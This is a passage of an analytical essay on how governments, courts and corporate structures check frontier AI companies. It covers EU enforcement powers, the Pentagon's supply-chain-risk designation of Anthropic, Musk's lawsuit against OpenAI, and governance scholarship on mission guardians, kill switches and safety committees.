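The European Commission has a more direct power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of turnover would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year.

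This power covers only the European market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere. The Commission also has little control over a model that only staff in California use. It may negotiate with a company before ordering anything and then make the company's promises binding, so it could influence a launch plan without the public noticing. No order to withdraw a frontier model is publicly known.

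### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

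Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June, likewise provides for voluntary testing by the National Security Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A tester or auditor who finds something alarming may still persuade a company to delay a release. A company may also cooperate because the administration can hurt it in other ways, such as by no longer buying from it.

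### Anthropic and the defense department

The defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic that July. In September, it insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding. This account comes from a petition Anthropic later filed in court, which The Vanguard USA describes in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

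The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, describes a wider refusal in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), where he complains that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Perhaps he meant the terms that applied before Anthropic offered to relax them, since the two sides never reached a new agreement. Confirming this would require the draft contracts.

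In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop the two remaining limits, and it refused. Public accounts identify only Dario Amodei with that decision, and they don't show whether the board voted or whether anyone consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deals with extreme harm from its models, so it did not obviously require either body to approve limits on military customers. The directors probably knew about the decision, even if they didn't make it, because the dispute was public and could cost the company a great deal.

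On 4 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, which comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. He made a second designation under section 3252 of title 10, a separate law on defense purchases. The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. The original contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the company puts its lost business at billions of dollars (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

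Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the one under section 3252 because it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government and could state no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

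On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that somebody will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so on this reading the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task mid-operation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the law depended on what the company did, whatever its reasons. They also excused Hegseth for not giving Anthropic the usual notice, because its reply would not have changed his mind.

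Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority is right that an army needs to know whether its software will work, but a customer who knows about a limit can buy something else. Nearly every software company also controls what its product will do, so if openly disclosed restrictions are enough to make a supplier a risk, it is hard to see which suppliers the law leaves out.

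Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse, citing the company's own warnings about frontier AI. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. At that point, the court had not announced a decision and the department was still excluding Claude.

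Anthropic lost the department as a customer, and the department did not get Claude without the two limits. By Bachrach and Baratz's definition, the department's threat failed, because Anthropic accepted the punishment and kept its terms. The punishment may have influenced other companies, but OpenAI says that its contracts with the department also forbid mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The department may have accepted OpenAI's terms because their wording leaves it more discretion, or because it had objected as much to Anthropic's public criticism as to Anthropic's terms, which would fit Judge Lin's finding.

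Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the department was still using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had failed. This makes the risk look less urgent than Hegseth claimed, although replacing software that people rely on can take months.

Anthropic could still sell Claude to companies and the public throughout. In late February, President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but the San Francisco court blocked that wider ban, and the September ruling does not bar Claude from the government as a whole. These measures restricted who could use the model but did not make Anthropic release, withdraw or alter anything.

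### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves when they added a for-profit arm. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). If he had won all of this, different people would have been deciding when OpenAI releases its models.

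On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He had dropped an earlier state-court case and filed this one in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. The jury found that the harm he alleged came before those dates.

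Musk is right that nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports an appeal there by his company xAI in a separate case about data-centre trade secrets. It is unclear whether Musk has filed an appeal in the OpenAI case.

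The result also leaves open how far a donor may enforce a nonprofit's mission. It does show that a donor who waits can lose the chance to enforce it. This is a serious limit, because a charity may drift from its purpose slowly and in private. Attorneys general are the usual enforcers, and California's has ten years to bring such a claim. Musk had brought California's attorney general, Bonta, into his case, but Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He argued partly that he was protected by the Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from many suits in federal court. If private parties cannot easily make an attorney general act, the mission's protection depends a good deal on whether the attorney general wants to enforce it.

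### Powers that exist and powers that officials have used

Robert Dahl's warning against confusing potential control with actual control applies to governments too. People often list powers like these as if they had already been used to check companies.

| Public body | Strongest relevant power | What it is known to have done by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Ask a court to enforce OpenAI's restructuring terms | Changed the restructuring; no known court action over a release under the terms |
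| California's attorney general, under general law | Ask a court to change how OpenAI tests models | Sued; no ruling yet |
| California, under SB 53 | Seek fines from developers that break their own frameworks | No fine known to have changed a release |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Seek similar fines | Nothing, since the act starts in 2027 |
| European Commission | Order a model off the European market | No such order known |
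| US defense department | Exclude a supplier from its purchases and its contractors' work for it | Excluded Claude; one designation stands |
| White House, under the accord | None that a court can enforce | Obtained six companies' signatures |

The right-hand column contains no court or agency order that changed a model's release date. Claude Fable 5's suspension is an obvious candidate, but it is not clear enough who was responsible for it. The table could also understate the power of public bodies, because a company may hold back a model to avoid a lawsuit. A draft launch plan revised after a lawyer mentioned the Commission would be good evidence of this, but outsiders are unlikely to see one.

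### Whether officials should have the last word

The argument for public override is that the people who bear the risk have no say in the company's decisions. If a model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, it endangers patients who had no vote in the company and no seat on its board. Competition strengthens the argument, because a careful company loses less ground when a rule also binds its rivals. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and safety. According to the Ukrainian news site Fraza (2026), he called this a significant concession, since the leading American companies are only a few months apart. Amodei wants governments to set rules that bind all of them, including limits on training or release when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. OpenAI,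 in its principles on military use, says companies should help inform those decisions and "not make them alone".

The objection is that override gives the decision to another small group. One cabinet secretary, Hegseth, decided to exclude Claude without the usual notice, and Anthropic told the court that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Officials also would not always favour caution. Hegseth was punishing a company for keeping restrictions, and an official who can stop a reckless release might also be able to force one.

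Governments have money at stake too. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helping turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI despite this dependence. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies give the Trump administration 5% of their shares. A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its offering. A government with such a stake would lose money whenever it delayed a valuable model.

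Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued for distributing power broadly, so that more of the world can help society adapt to AI. Wide access would let more people build defences, but it would not give them a say in whether the next model comes out.

One advantage of public decisions over the company decisions of 2026 is that it is clearer who is responsible for them. Hegseth's name is on the exclusion of Claude, two courts have examined what he did, and a dissenting judge has published her reasons. When OpenAI released Astra, it did not say who had accepted the remaining risk.

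## What governance studies predict, and which checks would hold

As far as outsiders know, no court or agency has changed a model's release date, so restraint still has to come mainly from inside the companies. Some legal scholars think the insiders charged with protecting a company's mission will give in to financial pressure, while others worry that insiders who answer to nobody can wreck the company and damage its mission as well.

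### Why a mission might give way to money

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their reasoning and adapts it to AI.

Suppose a company avoids a harmful but profitable practice, and a bidder offers stockholders a high price because he plans to adopt it. A stockholder who dislikes the harm may still sell, because her few shares will almost never decide whether the bid succeeds. Say she would gain $1,000 by selling and would pay $5,000 to prevent the harm. If her shares have a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth 50 cents to her and costs her $1,000. When everyone reasons this way, the bid succeeds even if most stockholders wanted it to fail. Directors who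 expect this adopt the practice themselves to keep bidders away. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

The usual remedy is to move power from stockholders to founders or to a board that resembles a charity's. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something like this, and the Harvard chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. A young company can't pay for scarce researchers and computing power entirely in cash, so it pays partly in shares. The employees and suppliers who receive those shares, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", then want profit as much as any stockholder does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. The chapter suggests that OpenAI's directors misjudged the staff and Microsoft in 2023 because a nonprofit board was far removed from both.

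This argument's claim about leverage has held up well, but its claim about motives is less certain because nobody can tell how much money and loyalty each influenced the staff's actions that November. In July 2026, employees of AI companies publicly asked for a slower pace, though many presumably owned shares. OpenAI researchers also raised the concerns that led the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

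Hart and Zingales's account of takeovers doesn't fit Anthropic, even now that the public can buy its shares. Any four of its seven founders can direct just over half of the general votes, so no founder can claim that their own vote makes no difference. The founders may still let the company drift toward putting profit first, but they would know they were doing it.

Anthropic seemed to drift from its mission when it withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, especially as it gave competition as the reason, but two months later it gave its board and trustees a say over decisions that rely on competitors' behaviour. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in 2025, but the attorneys general made it keep a committee that can halt releases. A prediction of slow drift needs a deadline, or its supporters can always say that a company which has kept its mission hasn't finished drifting.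 It would be fairer to list each firm's commitments in advance and record which ones it later loosened or tightened.

### Guardians who do too much: the Ben & Jerry's case

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much. A company can reward managers for profit because profit is measurable. Nobody knows how to write a similar contract for benefiting humanity, so guardians have no financial reason to pursue the mission well. If they also choose their own successors, investors can't replace them for pursuing it badly. The result may be what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

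They found only one company that had tried such guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-member board on which nine directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board looked after the social mission and the brand, and could block trademark uses it reasonably thought would damage the brand.

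For two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disputes in private. In 2008, by the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the board objected.

In 2021, Ben & Jerry's board decided to stop ice cream sales beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Avi Zinger, who held the Israeli licence, could not legally stop serving those areas because Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate by location. That July, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement.

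At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled with him by giving him what he needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed areas. The independent board sued Unilever twice. In 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees on the board.

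The directors lost the dispute and then their seats, but the damage to investors is harder to establish than Fried and Reiter suggest. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but acknowledge that it had also published disappointing results. According to the headline of an article they cite for the fall, rising commodity prices were to blame. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned, which was linked in a headline in their footnotes to a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor.

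The claim about the mission also needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the board had done nothing, Zinger would have kept selling ice cream in the same places under his licence. The directors lost something real by giving up the chance to refuse a later renewal, but they did not cause sales that would otherwise have stopped.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which its articles called "nonpartisan". If so, a vague mandate may deserve as much blame as the lack of accountability. This matters for OpenAI because nobody outside the company knows exactly what "safety and security" covers.

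Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper, which is a reason to check his account against the other side's court filings, many of which the paper cites.

### OpenAI as the second case

Fried and Reiter interpret OpenAI's November 2023 crisis the same way. The directors nearly destroyed the company, Sam Altman returned, and Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, whom the paper counts among the more safety-minded researchers, eventually left to start competing firms.

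The dismissal put investors' money at risk, but only briefly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that employees sold shares in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, close to the $86 billion expected before the dismissal. Investors had also accepted something like this risk when they bought their shares, since OpenAI had warned them in writing that its mission took precedence over profit and that they should regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

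Whether the directors achieved the opposite of their aim depends on what the aim was. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, found that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Fried and Reiter reply that double trouble followed whatever the motive. But if the directors mainly wanted a chief executive they could trust, their failure to get one doesn't show that they made OpenAI's models more dangerous. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe.

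Fried and Reiter don't expect a repeat soon. OpenAI has new directors, and holding back its models would achieve less now that competitors have caught up. Engineers could also take an abandoned project elsewhere. But they think the risk will grow over the long run, because nobody can predict who will hold the board seats in twenty years.

### How much two cases can prove

Fortune (2026) counted only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, and noted that the third, Anthropic, had just filed confidentially to sell shares. The count depends on the definition. Fried and Reiter leave out the chocolate maker Hershey, which a school's trust controls, and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which a Danish foundation controls. Both owners need the company's profits to fund their charitable work, so they seldom have a reason to sacrifice profit. Excluding these companies makes sense,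 but it also removes two long-lived examples of control by a mission-driven owner.

Counting years as well as companies gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Ben & Jerry's had its guardians for about 25 years, and OpenAI has combined guardians with investors for about seven. That makes two meltdowns in 32 company-years, or about 6% a year. If meltdowns happen randomly at a constant rate, which is a generous assumption, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 23% a year. The chance of at least one meltdown in a decade could be from 7% to 90%.

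The absence of a meltdown at Anthropic adds very little evidence, because the directors its trust had appointed became a majority only in April 2026. If the risk of a meltdown were 6% a year, a company would have about a 96% chance of getting from then to the end of November without one, even if investors had no power to remove its guardians.

Fried and Reiter mostly claim only that such guardians can fail, and two cases are enough to show that. They say that guardians might work indefinitely at other firms. But their evidence is skewed towards dramatic failures, because guardians who succeed may leave no public trace. The factory in Vermont became known through a later lawsuit, and the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became public only because its chair, Zico Kolter, had to testify.

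### Whether investors should be able to dismiss a guardian

Fried and Reiter favour giving investors a right to remove the guardians, which they call a "kill switch", because guardians who fear dismissal should avoid unreasonable decisions. Ideally, investors would never use it. Fried and Reiter expect that if humanity were at risk, a large majority of investors would not want to remove the guardians, or would hold back for fear of public anger or government action. In their summary of the paper, they predict that any future company with guardians will copy Anthropic and include such a right.

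The opposing view is that guardians provide no real check if investors can dismiss them. Zach Stein-Perlman leaned toward this view in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Guardians make a difference only when they disagree with investors, which is also when investors have a reason to remove them. Fried and Reiter's answer works if investors can recognise a real danger. But a dangerous model may not have hurt anyone yet, and the executives who want to sell it will have plausible arguments that it is safe, so investors could sincerely decide that the guardians were being unreasonable.

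The two sides partly address different questions. Fried and Reiter's case is strongest as advice to investors. They concede that a termination right makes guardians more likely to do too little, and say they don't know whether society is better off when investors can't remove OpenAI's guardians.

It has also become weaker as advice to Anthropic's investors. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter expected new share sales to dilute the founders and reduce their ability to stop other investors from using the termination right. Three months later, Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that the company planned to give the founders extra votes to insulate them from outside stockholders. The founders now have those votes. If Zvi Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, outside investors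 can't use the termination right to protect their money.

Delaying the stockholders' right to remove the guardians might satisfy both sides better. A company could require stockholders to publish their reasons and then wait a year before the guardians lost their seats. Stockholders could still remove guardians who had become preoccupied with an unrelated cause, but rarely in time to force the release of a particular model. However, the guardians could make terrible decisions during that year. A right delayed this long would not have helped OpenAI's investors in 2023, when the company nearly fell apart within five days.

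### Making a safety committee compulsory

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) examine OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and consider the governance structures these companies devised to be full of conflicts. They propose amending corporate law to require a safety committee on every AI startup's board, rather than leaving founders to choose who oversees the company.

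Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies do little good, because other companies will rush to take the profitable opportunities that the guarded ones turn down. Their argument supports a legal duty, which could bind every company.

But American states write most corporate law, and a company can move to a more lenient state. A Delaware rule would not apply to SpaceX, xAI's owner, which is incorporated in Texas. If SpaceX had to form a committee, its members would come from a board that Elon Musk elects. OpenAI's safety committee originally included Altman himself. To be useful, the law would have to specify who picks the members and what they are entitled to see.

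Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, argued in 2023 that even creative governance will struggle to tame the profit motive in companies that need so much investment, an argument Fried and Reiter cite. In 2024, he noted that enforcing a nonprofit's duties usually falls to state attorneys general, who are too busy and understaffed to do it well. Two attorneys general have since partly countered that concern by making OpenAI change its restructuring, and California's has also sued the company. Neither has yet tested the safety terms in court.

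In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026), Tallarita and Frazier discussed Anthropic's prospectus and what would make a commitment to safety last when it clearly conflicts with profit. The studies suggest six things to find out about a body that is supposed to enforce such a commitment.

### Six questions to ask about a check

| Question | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
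| --- | --- | --- |
| Can it appoint or dismiss? | Yes, every company director | Partly: four of seven directors, but not the chief executive |
| Does it get information independently? | Partly: Kolter sees the board's papers, which the company prepares | Partly: trustees receive risk reports with internal criticism and can order outside reviews |
| Does it have its own staff? | None known for oversight | None known |
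| Can the people it checks abolish it? | Not without its board's consent, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board | Apparently yes, if the founders and enough employees agree |
| Must it publish its vetoes? | No known duty | No known duty, and no veto over ordinary releases |
| Who checks it in turn? | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The company and long-standing stockholders, who can sue |

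Some of these answers are uncertain, including how independent the trust's majority was when it began. In April 2026, Fried and Reiter counted Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, among the trust's four directors, but loops, writing in October, put her in a seat that common stockholders filled. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether the trust really elected a majority and answered "kinda." An older rule required certain matters to have the support of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. Under that rule, the trust's four directors, at 57%, could have blocked those matters but not carried them alone. It is unclear whether the rule survived the listing.

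The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets, or when the expense would clearly be unreasonable. The lawyers did not say who settles a dispute over a refusal, which would matter if trustees wanted the raw test results for a model due out the following week.

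The trust also had only three of its intended five trustees in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, that month. He was a former justice of California's Supreme Court and was then running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives the trust a modest sum for expenses. Three busy people with a small budget would find it hard to examine a frontier model themselves.

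The enforcers in the last row want different things. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes, stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but they are unlikely to sue trustees who let it do something profitable and unsafe. An attorney general could object to that, at least in principle. So the Foundation has the better supervisor, provided the attorney general hears about the problem.

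Adding up the answers would be misleading, because strength in one place doesn't make up for failure in another. To stop a dangerous model, a committee must hear about it in time, understand the danger, be willing to object, and then get its way. As an invented example, suppose the chances of these steps are 50%, 70%, 60% and 90%, each given the steps before it. The committee then succeeds in 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 19%, of cases. A perfect legal veto would raise the last figure to 100%, but the result to only 21%. Better information that raised the first figure to 80% would raise the result to 30%.

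OpenAI's committee probably resembles this example, with strong rights at the end of the release process but doubtful information at the start. For ordinary releases, the trust may learn a good deal from the risk reports, but its power is weaker because its trustees must work through directors who may disagree. If the dispute becomes serious, the founders may be able to remove the trust.

### What the remedies would cost

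Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company, could improve the first two steps. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organisations would assess its models in this way. A team of twenty at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every 80 minutes in the third quarter. The bigger drawbacks are the risk of leaking trade secrets and the evaluators' gradual loss of independence. An organisation that needs the company's permission to return next year may soften its criticism.

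Evaluators also need to choose what they examine. OpenAI, for instance, had the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack look at only seven days in July, which left out the earlier warning signs. Evaluators who could report directly to Kolter, and whose contract only his committee could end, would be much more useful to the Foundation than evaluators who report to management.

A published record of vetoes would let outsiders see whether a committee ever uses its power. It should list how many models the committee reviewed and how many it stopped. It should also include requests for more data that changed a launch date, because otherwise a committee could avoid recording a veto by calling it something else. But members may hesitate to object if they expect the share price to fall when the veto is published, and a description of a model's weakness could help attackers. Publishing the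 details six months late would reduce both problems, though it would be too late to affect that release.

The Foundation could put more people on its own board who do not sit on the company's. Two of its eleven directors are separate in this way now, and four more would make a majority. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises research on foundation-owned companies, which suggests that some separation helps to keep the pursuit of profit from taking over. The research also suggests that such companies do well when the foundation's directors feel like owners, which is harder for people who rarely see the business. The directors of 2023 were not close enough to the staff to predict what employees would do, so separate directors would need their own analysts and regular contact with employees. Fried and Reiter mention a risk that people who sit only on the company's board will feel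 more distant from the mission and give it less weight.

Pay could also change what employees want. The Harvard chapter suggests shares that employees receive only if the company meets safety goals over, say, three years. But whoever measures safety would gain a lot of influence over pay, and some harms may appear long after the three years are up. The shares tied to safety may also be too few to change what employees want. Suppose an employee has $1 million in shares, a fifth of them tied to safety, and expects an early release to raise the share price by 30% and add a 10% chance of missing the safety goal. Her other shares would gain $240,000. The tied shares, worth $260,000 if the goal is met, would lose $26,000 in expected value because of the added risk, so she would still gain financially from the early release.

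The same chapter describes loans that would make it expensive for a company to break a promise. One kind requires no repayment if the company meets its social goals. Another charges low interest but converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes existing shareholders' stakes. The main doubt the chapter raises is whether anyone would lend on such terms to a private startup that couldn't raise money from ordinary investors. Anthropic can now do so, but it has promised to spend about $900 billion on computing, and lenders willing to risk never being repaid could cover only a tiny part of that.
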